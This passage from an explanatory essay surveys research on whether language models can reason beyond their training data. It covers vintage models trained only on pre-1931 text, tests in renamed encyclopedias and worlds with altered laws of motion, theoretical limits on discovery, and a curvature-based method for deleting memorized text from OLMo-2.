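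Knowledge can also leak in after pretraining, from the modern models that help train a text predictor to answer questions. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period, but they also used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version answered in numbered lists, like an article on a modern website. The programmer Simon Willison noted this dependence on modern models when he wrote about the release, and contrasted the chat version with the base model, which had no such help.

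Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method. They accepted a training answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers, and people checked them. The researchers then trained a version of TypewriterLM on these examples to write questions for the rest. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the version trained on the first thousand examples won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, whose training used answers written freely by modern models. The stricter method apparently did little harm to performance, at least at this modest level of ability.

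### Scanning errors and unfamiliar wording

Every text from before 1931 began on paper, and the software that converts the pages into digital text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues show a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* in which stray symbols break up most lines and some words are unreadable. For the same amount of computation, their models trained on automatically scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on copies of the same texts that people had typed out. A simple automatic cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

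Newer software based on AI models reads old pages more accurately, but it sometimes fills a gap with a modern fact, so better scanning can increase leakage. Scanning errors are probably worse for physics than for stories, because a reader can guess a damaged word from its neighbours, but if the software drops an exponent from Wien's formula, the surrounding text doesn't supply it. None of the experiments has measured this.

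The wording of test questions also matters. Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. They removed scenes that require modern knowledge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite a sample of the rest in the style of 1800, so "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table also gives scores on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a test of difficult science questions for schoolchildren that is unrelated to Chollet's grid puzzles. Guessing would give about 25% on either test.

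| Model | School science, difficult questions | Everyday scenes, modern wording | Everyday scenes, old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 23.9% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 27.9% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 35.6% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 28.2% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 51.6% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, leads GPT-1900 by 15.9 points when the questions use modern wording and by 5.2 points when they use old wording. Talkie comes within two points of Qwen3-4B, a much more recent model with about a third as many parameters. Unfamiliar questions can make models, like people from earlier generations, look less able than they are.

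GPT-1900's score in the science column is no better than guessing, which is harder to excuse. Some of the questions use later knowledge or modern phrasing, and this was the base model, before Hla's extra training in physics. Still, someone who scores at chance on school science would not be a candidate for discovering quantum mechanics.

### Other vintage models, and the wait for larger ones

Other projects could separate the causes better by training several models that differ only in their cutoff. A group of economic historians has built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. All the cutoffs fall after the discovery of the quantum, but the earliest models could attempt general relativity or Heisenberg's theory of 1925. Comparing the models would also show how much an extra decade of text helps.

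Hla's second model, *GPT-1905*, has the same number of parameters as GPT-1900 and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text. The text covers Planck's early work on radiation but not Einstein's papers of 1905. This is close to what Einstein had to work with when he proposed the light quantum, so the model is a better starting point for that discovery than one with a cutoff at 1900. Hla reports no results on physics problems in the description of the model.

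The table compares the main models. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, and the last column gives this product relative to GPT-1900's.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters (billions) | Tokens processed (billions) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 | 40 | 2 |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 4 | 80 | 4 |
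| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 140 | 14 |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 260 | 47 |

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which would be about 700 on this scale. Levine and colleagues planned to release a vintage model of similar ability in summer 2026. In mid-September their project page still described it as in training, and they do not seem to have released it by early October. *Time Machine Experiments*, also from September, still lists talkie among the largest models of its kind.

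Hla's project is still the main test of whether a model can rediscover modern physics. Most new work since the summer has had other aims. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese with a deliberate cutoff, intended for research on historical language and on cutoffs themselves. *Time Machine Experiments* proposes using vintage models to learn about people today.

### What a failure shows

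Moving a model's training cutoff back to 1900 removes the concept of the quantum, along with nearly all other training text. With less text, the model must either be smaller or train on too little for its size. Developers often aim for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Talkie had exactly 20, and GPT-1900 had fewer than 7. The older text also contains more scanning errors. If such a model fails to discover the quantum, the missing concept is therefore only one of several possible reasons.

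The language of the training texts also matters. Planck, Wien, Boltzmann and Einstein published their main papers in German, while GPT-1905 and TypewriterLM learned from English texts, as talkie mostly did. A model that has never seen Boltzmann's 1877 paper, or has seen only an English summary, lacks a source that Planck had. If it failed to do what Planck did, we would still not know whether it could have succeeded with the same knowledge.

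GPT-1900's failure to discover the quantum is very weak evidence that reasoning cannot go far beyond what a model has learned. If, to use invented numbers, a model this weak has a 1% chance of finding the quantum when reasoning can go that far and a 0.1% chance when it cannot, a success would make the first view ten times as likely relative to the second, provided that nobody could trace the answer to leaked text. A failure would reduce that relative likelihood by only about 1%. Anyone who thought that Newton could have understood quantum physics with a good teacher has no reason to change their mind because GPT-1900 did not discover it.

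A model's failure to discover the quantum would mean more if the model had first passed two easier tests. The first is solving ordinary physics problems of its own time, such as using Wien's formula to calculate how much light a hot body gives off at a given frequency. The second is applying quanta to a new case after a lesson on them in the prompt. If a model passed both and still never found the quantum unaided, that would be real evidence that understanding a concept is easier than discovering it. GPT-1900's score on school science suggests that it would fail the first test.

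Modern systems are much stronger at physics. According to a Russian press report, *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems, though these required known methods rather than new ideas. Running Hassabis's test on a model that strong would be far more interesting, but there may not be enough old text to train one. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, while Qwen3-4B was trained on about 36 trillion. A cutoff in 1911 or 1900 would leave even less text.

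Planck learned from far less text than any of these models. Someone who reads 50 books of 100,000 words every year for 25 years reads 125 million words. GPT-1900 was trained on more than a hundred times as many and still could not answer school science questions. Planck also had teachers, laboratories and everyday experience of handling objects, so the comparison is not quite fair. But on Chollet's definition, which counts how much experience a learner needs to reach a given skill, it suggests that today's training methods work much less well than a nineteenth-century education.

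## Tests of current models on invented worlds and disguised history

Vintage language models have so far been too weak to reveal much about reasoning. Researchers can instead take a strong current model and change the questions so that its knowledge no longer helps. They can rename every person and city in a set of documents, which makes the model's memory of the real ones useless, or invent a world in which a steady push gives a block a steady speed, which makes its memory of Newton's laws misleading. The model keeps its ability, so the drop in its score gives an estimate of how much it had relied on memory.

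### Real facts under invented names

*SYNTHWORLDS* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of a small encyclopedia, each with over 6,000 pages, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. One version uses real names and the other replaces them with invented ones, so the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The sentences and the links between pages have the same structure in both, so every question about one version has a counterpart in the other that takes the same steps to answer.

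The first task has 1,200 questions, each combining two to four facts from different pages. In one, the model has to name the person after whom the actor Ryan Reynolds's birthplace is named. It must first find the city, Vancouver, and then its namesake, George Vancouver. In the renamed version, Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, who was born in Metronis, a city named after Altheon Metronis. In the second task, the model starts on one page and has to reach another within 30 steps by following links.

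Gu and colleagues call the difference between a model's scores in the two worlds its knowledge advantage. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without any documents, the models scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the real world and almost zero on the renamed ones, which confirms that they could not answer the renamed questions from memory. When the models navigated using only the names of the links, the knowledge advantage was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and two Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot, and about 20 for the other three.

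The researchers then let the models look things up. The table shows how much this changed the knowledge advantage, in points.

| Help the model received | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: one search before answering | 4.0 wider | 1.3 wider |
| Questions: repeated searches between steps of reasoning | 5.2 narrower | 10.3 narrower |
| Navigation: text of each page as well as its links | 9.3 narrower | 7.0 narrower |

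A single search raised scores in both worlds, but it helped more in the real one. This seems to be mainly because the search software, which used a language model to index the pages, found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar. When the researchers gave the models ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the models did at least as well in the renamed world as in the real one. So these models could combine facts they had never seen before about as well as familiar ones, as long as they were given the facts.

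In navigation, a gap remained even when the models could read the pages, because knowledge allows shortcuts. One model on its way to the page for the Brussels area reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and would probably link to it, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When the models saw only links, GPT-5-mini used at least one outside name like this in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. When they could also read the page text, these figures fell to 35% and 15%.

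Renaming removes facts but not concepts. Derek Veylan is still a person who was born in a city, and Gu and colleagues deliberately kept general knowledge, such as the fact that hospitals have doctors. Their models were like someone who has moved to a foreign country, whereas Newton in a modern lecture would also lack many of the concepts.

### Worlds with different laws of motion

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, changed the laws of physics instead of the names. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each received 10 or 12 observations of an imaginary world in everyday language, and then went through four stages:

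- Induction: propose a small set of rules that explains all the observations.
- Formulation: restate the rules so that somebody else could apply them, with definitions and limits.
- Prediction: use the rules to say what happens in five new situations.
- Review: look for errors in the earlier stages.

Each stage took place in a fresh session, and the model saw only the final text of earlier stages. Each model went through each world five times, for 15 trials per world. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled their disagreements. To pass, a trial had to succeed at each of the first three stages, and in two of the worlds the rules also had to be well organized. The models could not use certain terms from modern physics, such as "acceleration" and "energy", when stating their rules, even to say that the terms did not apply.

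In ordinary physics, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), but in Zhang's first world it equals mass times velocity (F = mv). A block moves at full speed the instant somebody pulls it and stops the instant they let go. A stone released from a moving hand drops straight down.

Suppose a steady force of 6 units pushes each of two blocks, of 1 and 2 kilograms, over 60 metres. In the world of F = mv, their speeds are 6/1 = 6 and 6/2 = 3 metres per second, so they take 10 and 20 seconds, and the heavier block takes twice as long. In ordinary physics without friction, 6 and 3 would be their accelerations in metres per second squared. Distance is then half the acceleration times the square of the time, so the blocks take √(120/6) ≈ 4.5 and √(120/3) ≈ 6.3 seconds, and the heavier one takes only 1.4 times as long. A model that described the new world correctly but calculated with the old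 formula would answer 1.4 instead of 2. The models never made this mistake in 45 numerical predictions about this world.

The models passed 6 of the 15 trials. Three of the failures, all by GPT-5.5, happened only because the rules were repetitive or badly connected, so the models passed 9 trials on physics alone. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five of its trials. Gemini failed four of its five, usually because it applied ordinary mechanics to observations that contradicted it.

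The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy bodies fall faster than light ones and smoke rises because that is its natural direction. The models again passed 6 trials, but these results are harder to interpret because training texts describe Aristotle's physics at length, mostly as a mistake. Zhang expected this to make models more likely to correct the theory, but a model could also recognize it and recall the rest. The scoring rewards such recall. For a question about a feather in a chamber without air, the required answer is Aristotle's view that no such chamber can exist, which none of the 12 observations implies. Claude failed one trial because it predicted that the feather would fall straight down.

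In the third, Decay World, every directly measured quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value each second. The models had to infer this from observations. For example, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks from 10 to 3.7 centimetres in 100 seconds, and a spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. Both fit a 1% loss per second, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37 and 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. The models found an acceptable set of rules in 7 of the 15 trials, but no trial passed overall. All 60 of their numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size.

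The models' most common error was to apply the decay to energy instead of speed, although the observations do not mention energy. A flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second and loses 1% of its speed each second should slow to 200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 73, after 100 seconds. In ordinary physics, a flywheel's energy grows with the square of its speed, so if the energy falls 1% a second, the speed falls only about 0.5% a second and is still about 121 after 100 seconds. The models had learned to analyze motion in terms of energy and apparently kept doing so even when they had correctly described the decay in words.

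The score of zero probably makes the models look worse than they were. Each trial contained four numerical predictions, and at 62% accuracy per prediction, only about one trial in seven would have all four right. The question about the radius of a marble's orbit after 60 seconds, starting from 1 metre, also has a second defensible answer. Zhang applies the 1% loss to the radius and gets 0.55 metres. But in the observations, moving bodies also slow down. If the marble loses 1% of its forward motion each second and gravity works as usual, the radius shrinks by about 2% a second, to 0.30 metres. Only 15 of the 60 predictions were for this question, so it cannot explain all 23 errors.

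The models were poor at noticing their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model reported no earlier error in its final review. Zhang did not test people, and physics students might also fall back on familiar formulas, so the experiment does not show that the habit is unique to machines. Five trials per model are also too few to rank the three models.

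### Famous discoveries without their names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a small test on episodes from the history of science. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters had to decide which of two theories was a reinterpretation. A reinterpretation makes the same predictions as an earlier theory with fewer assumptions. Einstein's relativity is the standard case. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had found much of the same mathematics but kept the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, which Einstein left out.

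In the first version of the test, the model saw the real names. In the other two, the researchers replaced every name with a neutral label. They kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data in one of these versions and removed them in the other. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 50%.

| Episode | Real names | Disguised, with statistics | Disguised, without statistics |
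|---|---|---|---|
| Faint supernovae: dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two episodes made up for the test | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Relativity was still recognizable in disguise because of its algebra. The theory contains the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At v = 0.6 the factor equals 1.25, so a clock moving at that speed takes 1.25 seconds to count one second. Anyone who has studied relativity would recognize the formula even with q in place of v. This one case raised the model's overall score. On the other disguised episodes, the model chose correctly in only 17 of 48 trials (35%) when it had the statistics.

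The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging. That fits the quasicrystals, but not the two made-up episodes. Accuracy on these two also fell from 83% to 25%, even though a model cannot recall a discovery that never happened unless the case closely resembles a real one. Replacing names with codes such as Q7 removed useful information along with the chance to recall the answer. A physicist who reads that "dust" makes a star look faint can judge whether that is plausible, but has much less to go on when told that Q7 reduces Q2. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing each city with another city and each person with another person.

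The test used one small model and five episodes, so it cannot show what stronger models would do. It does suggest that a high score on a famous case is weak evidence of good judgement unless the model also does well on cases it cannot recognize.

### Whether a machine can make the jump

Zahavy denies that language models can perform abduction (inventing hypotheses), so he would expect them to fail at inventing theories however large they are. According to Balani and Panda's *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), another reason he gives is that Einstein reached his starting assumption about gravity by imagining what a falling person would feel, while a language model has no body and knows falling only through words. Zahavy therefore proposes training models in simulated worlds where they can act and see what happens.

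Balani and Panda describe two replies. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction, from special relativity and quantum field theory, without imagining a fall. This shows that embodiment is not necessary in principle, though quantum field theory did not exist in 1915, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could not take the same route. Farmer argues that some abduction consists in recognizing that two things from separate theories are the same, such as the mass that makes an object hard to push and the mass that gravity pulls on. Recognizing this may not require a body.

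Balani and Panda add the case of Planck, who divided energy into packets without imagining any bodily experience. Their own explanation is that being wrong must have consequences for the thinker. In their account, Planck gave up an old assumption because classical physics predicted infinite energy and he could not accept that result. A false theory has no consequences for a language model whose parameters no longer change. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, kT ln 2 or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, but it is the same whether the bit belongs to a true theory or a false one. Balani and Panda also cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as tasks became harder, while a measure of the uncertainty in its answers hardly changed.

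Their version of 1900 is wrong on an important point, because Planck was trying to fit new measurements, not to avoid an infinity. A case from later physics would suit their argument better. *Null Controls* describes how physicists introduced the property of quarks called colour. One particle seemed to consist of three identical quarks in the same state, which quantum theory forbids, and giving each quark a different colour removed the contradiction. According to the paper, four of the eight concepts it examined in particle theory arose from a theoretical requirement of this kind, years before an experiment supported them.

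The claim about cost is also doubtful. A physicist's brain presumably uses about the same energy whether the theory in it is true or false. Planck revised his formula in response to a result from outside, and a model can receive such results too. Training adjusts its parameters when its predictions fail, and after training a developer can connect it to a program that rejects faulty proofs and makes it try again. The model can then abandon a hypothesis in its written reasoning without changing its parameters. Balani and Panda have a fair point about a model that answers once and never learns whether it was right, but many current systems do not work like that.

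### A limit set by the training data

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical limit on discovery. It builds on a method for estimating how likely the next observation is to be something new. Suppose a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The chance that her next bird belongs to a species she has not seen before is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. If she had seen each species on her list many times, a new one would be unlikely.

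The same reasoning applies to facts in training data. Let μ be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. According to an earlier theorem based on μ, language models must sometimes state falsehoods if they are well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things are true. But the theorem assumed that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model could almost never discover a new truth under this assumption.

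Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of statements that the data make plausible without settling. Each has a chance of being true between α and β. If one ignores some terms for calibration error and sampling error, the share of a model's statements that are discoveries lies between these limits:

α × (1 − ρ) × μ ≤ share of discoveries ≤ β × μ

ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With made-up values of 5% for μ, 0.1 for α, 0.4 for β and 0.5 for ρ, between 0.25% and 2% of the model's statements would be discoveries. Each discovery would come with between 1.5 and 9 false statements from the same frontier, so a model that makes discoveries must also make mistakes.

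To test this, the researchers trained models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once. The models then proposed chemical formulas for materials with given properties and, in a second task, changes to DNA sequences. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models trained on a larger share of one-off facts made more discoveries, though the link was weaker when repeated training had made a model badly calibrated.

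This theory limits how often a model makes discoveries but does not rule them out, since a model can make thousands of attempts. Finding the discoveries among the mistakes is much easier if a program can check the answers than if each one requires a laboratory. The theory also starts with a fixed set of possible statements. A new material is a new combination of known elements, so these experiments do not show how a model would acquire a new concept that it needs to state a discovery.

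### Problems with no answer to remember

A model cannot have memorized the answer to a question that nobody has answered. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a square give four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Large square grids give more pairs per point. If one unit is five grid steps, each point well inside the grid has 12 others at that distance, because 3² + 4² = 5², so there are about 6n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more pairs than a well-chosen grid. Specifically, for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

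According to Zhang, OpenAI reported in May 2026 that one of its internal models had constructed a counterexample and that nine outside mathematicians had helped verify it. Uzunoglu and colleagues mention two other results that models contributed to in 2026, one on the Jacobian conjecture and one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat what they have read, but they do not show how many problems the models failed to solve.

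These results only partly support Zahavy's opponents. His claim is about inventing premises, but a counterexample can come from a clever construction within existing mathematics. Zhang similarly points out that people had stated the problem and the test of success in advance, and that the model worked within a framework they had established. The model could also use everything it knew about mathematics, so the counterexample shows what a model can do with a great deal of knowledge. The tests with renamed encyclopedias and altered laws show how a model performs when some of its knowledge doesn't help.

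ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, comes closer to testing how a system forms hypotheses. Models had nearly solved the original puzzles by 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%. The new version consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

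The September figure comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. Changing the harness raised the score by 37 points, so each figure measures the model and its harness together.

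Abduction, in the ordinary sense, means making up a hypothesis to explain an observation, such as guessing that a button controls doors after pressing it and seeing a door open. Scores like these are therefore strong evidence against the claim that language models cannot do it at all. In a 2025 benchmark cited by Balani and Panda, models proposed good hypotheses in simple invented worlds but did much worse in complicated ones. Given how quickly the ARC scores rose, that result may no longer hold for the best models. But developers can train models on similar games, and by Chollet's definition such practice should reduce the credit for a high score. The games also rely on objects, goals and simple geometry, which are familiar to both models and people.

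### Using a concept and inventing one

GPT-5.5 worked out the law of the F = mv world in all five trials and calculated with it correctly, even though the law contradicts nearly everything about motion in its training data. This is good evidence that a model can use an unfamiliar rule, but GPT-5.5 did not need a new concept. Zhang's observations already included the terms effort, pace and heaviness, and one stated that twice the effort gives exactly twice the pace, whereas Planck had no observations that mentioned packets of energy.

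The experiment also leaves out the case most like teaching Newton, in which the model receives the new law and only has to apply it. Zhang withheld the law to test induction, so a wrong number in Decay World can mean either that the model never found the universal rate or that it found the rate but then calculated with the old physics. Repeating the predictions with the rule stated in the prompt would distinguish these two errors.

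Other evidence suggests that proposing an idea is harder than recognizing a good one. In an experiment in *Null Controls*, a system had to name the pattern missing from its description of some data. The missing pattern was 0.4 sin 3x. The system suggested sin πx, sin 3.7x and others, but never sin 3x, although its filter rated the right answer clearly higher when the researchers supplied it. *Null Controls* also surveys fourteen automated discovery programs and finds none that takes a theory that already fits the data and produces an equally accurate one with fewer assumptions, as Einstein did with Lorentz's.

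To test invention, researchers would need a world that no short rule can describe in the terms the model receives. For example, ten blocks might look and weigh the same, though some pairs attract each other and others repel. A model could memorize all 45 pairs, but a single hidden property with two values would explain them if blocks with the same value repel and blocks with different values attract. A current model would recognize this at once as electric charge, just as the small model recognized relativity by its algebra. So the hidden property would have to behave unlike anything in physics or mathematics that people have written about, yet be simple enough for the researchers to tell when a model had found it.

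## Attempts to separate reasoning from stored facts inside a model

Tests with renamed encyclopedias and altered laws change the questions but not the model. Other researchers delete some of a model's knowledge, or move it to a separate store, and then check how well the model still reasons. This is the most direct way to test separation in construction, the claim that a system's intelligence could work with most of its knowledge removed.

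### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy argued for such a system in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In his view, pretraining does two unrelated things: it gives the network a great deal of knowledge, and it makes the network intelligent, because predicting text leads it to develop small algorithms, such as those that let it learn from examples in a prompt. Karpathy wants to keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, and calls what would remain the cognitive core.

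He suspects that models rely too much on their knowledge and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He also considers parameters a poor place to keep facts. A model asked about a book from memory gives roughly correct answers, but it does much better with the chapter in its prompt. Patel calculated how little storage Llama 3 has for its training data, which was about 15 trillion tokens. With 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the model has about 0.07 bits per training token, far too little to keep the text itself.

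The idea also has a practical appeal, which Sean Goedecke explains in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* before arguing against the idea. A model that sorts email runs every word through the parameters that store the order of the kings of England. A small model that searched for such facts when it needed them could run on a phone. Small models have improved. GPT-3 scored around 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and one of Google's Gemma models now scores around 65% with a fifty-eighth of the parameters. But MMLU tests knowledge as well as reasoning, so the comparison does not show that the smaller model gave up knowledge to keep its reasoning ability. Developers also often train small models to imitate the output of large ones, so a small model may get some of its reasoning ability from a model that stores far more facts.

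Goedecke's main objection is that reasoning may depend on facts. People learn techniques from concrete examples and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. Those examples might be "load-bearing", so a model stripped of them would lose the technique too. He adds that larger models seem to form better abstractions. Researchers find a recognizable pattern for dogs inside a small model, and they also find patterns for "animal" and "pet" inside a large one. This second point is an argument against making models small more than against removing facts, since a large model with few facts would still have room for abstractions.

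The experiments with renamed encyclopedias partly support Karpathy's view, since invented names did not hurt the performance of models given all the necessary documents. But those models had learned to reason by training on text full of real facts, and they still had all their knowledge during the test.

### Deleting what few texts use

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tried deleting memorized material from a trained model (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*). They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. Their method relies on curvature, which measures how much a model's predictions worsen when its parameters change.

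Training lowers the loss, which is the average −log p penalty on the model's predictions. A direction is a particular combination of changes to many parameters. Near a minimum, shifting the parameters a small distance s in some direction raises the loss by about ½ × c × s², where c is the curvature in that direction. For a shift of 0.1, a curvature of 100 adds 0.5 to the loss and a curvature of 1 adds 0.005.

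Merullo and colleagues looked for memorized text in the directions where curvature, averaged over many texts, is lowest. For a single memorized passage, the curvature in some directions is very high, because reciting exact words depends on precise parameter values. But those directions matter little to other texts, so their average curvature is low. Suppose there are 1,000 texts and two directions. The first direction has a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. The second has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for the other 999, so its average is 0.1.

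The procedure has three steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. At each chosen weight matrix (a table of parameters that multiplies the numbers passing through it), record the numbers going in. Also record the gradients, which show how small changes in the numbers coming out would affect the loss.
2. Find the main patterns among the inputs and among the gradients. Each pairing of an input pattern with a gradient pattern defines one component of the matrix. Its estimated curvature is the strength of one pattern times the strength of the other.
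3. Rank the components by curvature, keep the highest until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If a tiny matrix has two input patterns with strengths 8 and 2, and two gradient patterns with strengths 9 and 1, multiplying them gives four components with curvatures 72, 18, 8 and 2. The first accounts for more than 60% of the total, so the procedure deletes the other three. OLMo-2 has 32 layers, and Merullo and colleagues edited two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25, which they had found by trial worked best.

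Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word when given their beginnings, compared with 3.4% afterwards. For famous quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the method, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which needs a list of passages to forget, reduced that rate only to 60%. The table shows how much of its original score the edited model kept on different kinds of task.

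| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

This order is encouraging for Karpathy's proposal, since recitation nearly disappeared and logic survived. But the edited model kept roughly four-fifths of its score on factual recall, so it was far from a core without facts. It also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and its average penalty per token rose by about 0.18. Nor does a good score on logic guarantee sound reasoning. In one example of improved reasoning that Merullo and colleagues print, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true but still reaches the right answer.

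A similar edit raised an image classifier's accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. The researchers had trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of the pictures, and it could learn these labels only by memorizing them. After the edit, it gave the false label to 3.5% of these pictures, down from 81.6%. So memorized material can reduce general ability, as Karpathy suspects, though here the memorized material was wrong.

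### Why arithmetic suffers

Most people would count arithmetic as reasoning, so its decline is a problem for anyone who hopes to delete facts and keep everything else. In one test problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added the three numbers and got 220 instead of 260. On the mathematics part of a harder exam, the model's score fell from 23.4% to 15.8% after the edit, while its score on the computer science part stayed at about 26%.

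Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations without deciding between them. A model of this size may remember sums instead of working them out, as an adult remembers 7 × 8. Or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Earlier research gives some support to each. One group found that language models do arithmetic with many narrow rules of thumb, and another found that they add numbers by a method resembling trigonometry. It would be useful to test whether the edit damages rare sums more than common ones.

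In general, the less often a type of fact probably appeared in training text, the more of it the edit destroyed. The edited model was nearly as good as before at naming a country's largest city, but its score for naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%.

Both explanations of the arithmetic result are compatible with what the method measures. Average curvature shows how much of the training text relies on a component, whatever the component does. A procedure that few texts need has low curvature, as a rare fact does, while a very common fact has high curvature, as a general skill does. The edit therefore separates the common from the rare, which only partly matches the difference between reasoning and facts. Calculations with quantum amplitudes are much rarer in ordinary text than arithmetic word problems, so the edit may be even more likely to damage them.

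### Which layers recall and which reason

Engineers could separate recall from reasoning more cleanly if the two took place in different layers. Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) report in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* that they do. The researchers had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions immediately, then again after reasoning step by step. They used the first score to measure knowledge and the gain in score to measure reasoning.

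A 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen got 67.8% of MMLU questions right when it answered immediately. Reasoning made 11.4% of these right answers wrong, a loss of 7.7 percentage points, but corrected 36.5% of the wrong answers, a gain of 11.8 points. Accuracy rose to 71.8%. Across all 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 19 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 in history and 3 in political science.

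Increasing model size improved knowledge more than reasoning. Accuracy on immediate answers rose from 53.9% in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 79.5% in the one with 32 billion. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 3.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.0 points at 7 billion and 1.5 points at 32 billion. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement between 1.5 and 7 billion to the larger models changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones when they reasoned.

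A model that already gets 80% right has few errors left to correct, so the later fall doesn't mean that large models reason worse. Training also matters a good deal. QwQ, which is the same size as the largest Qwen but was trained specifically for reasoning, gained 7.9 points. An immediate answer is not pure recall, since a model can do some calculation inside its layers before it writes anything.

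To locate knowledge and reasoning, Yang and colleagues compared the activity of each layer under the two instructions. In the two models whose results they plot, activity was almost identical in the lower layers and diverged in the higher ones. They infer that knowledge sits mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But the models had to give a single letter under one instruction and a long explanation under the other. Higher layers are closer to the output, so this difference alone would probably make their activity diverge.

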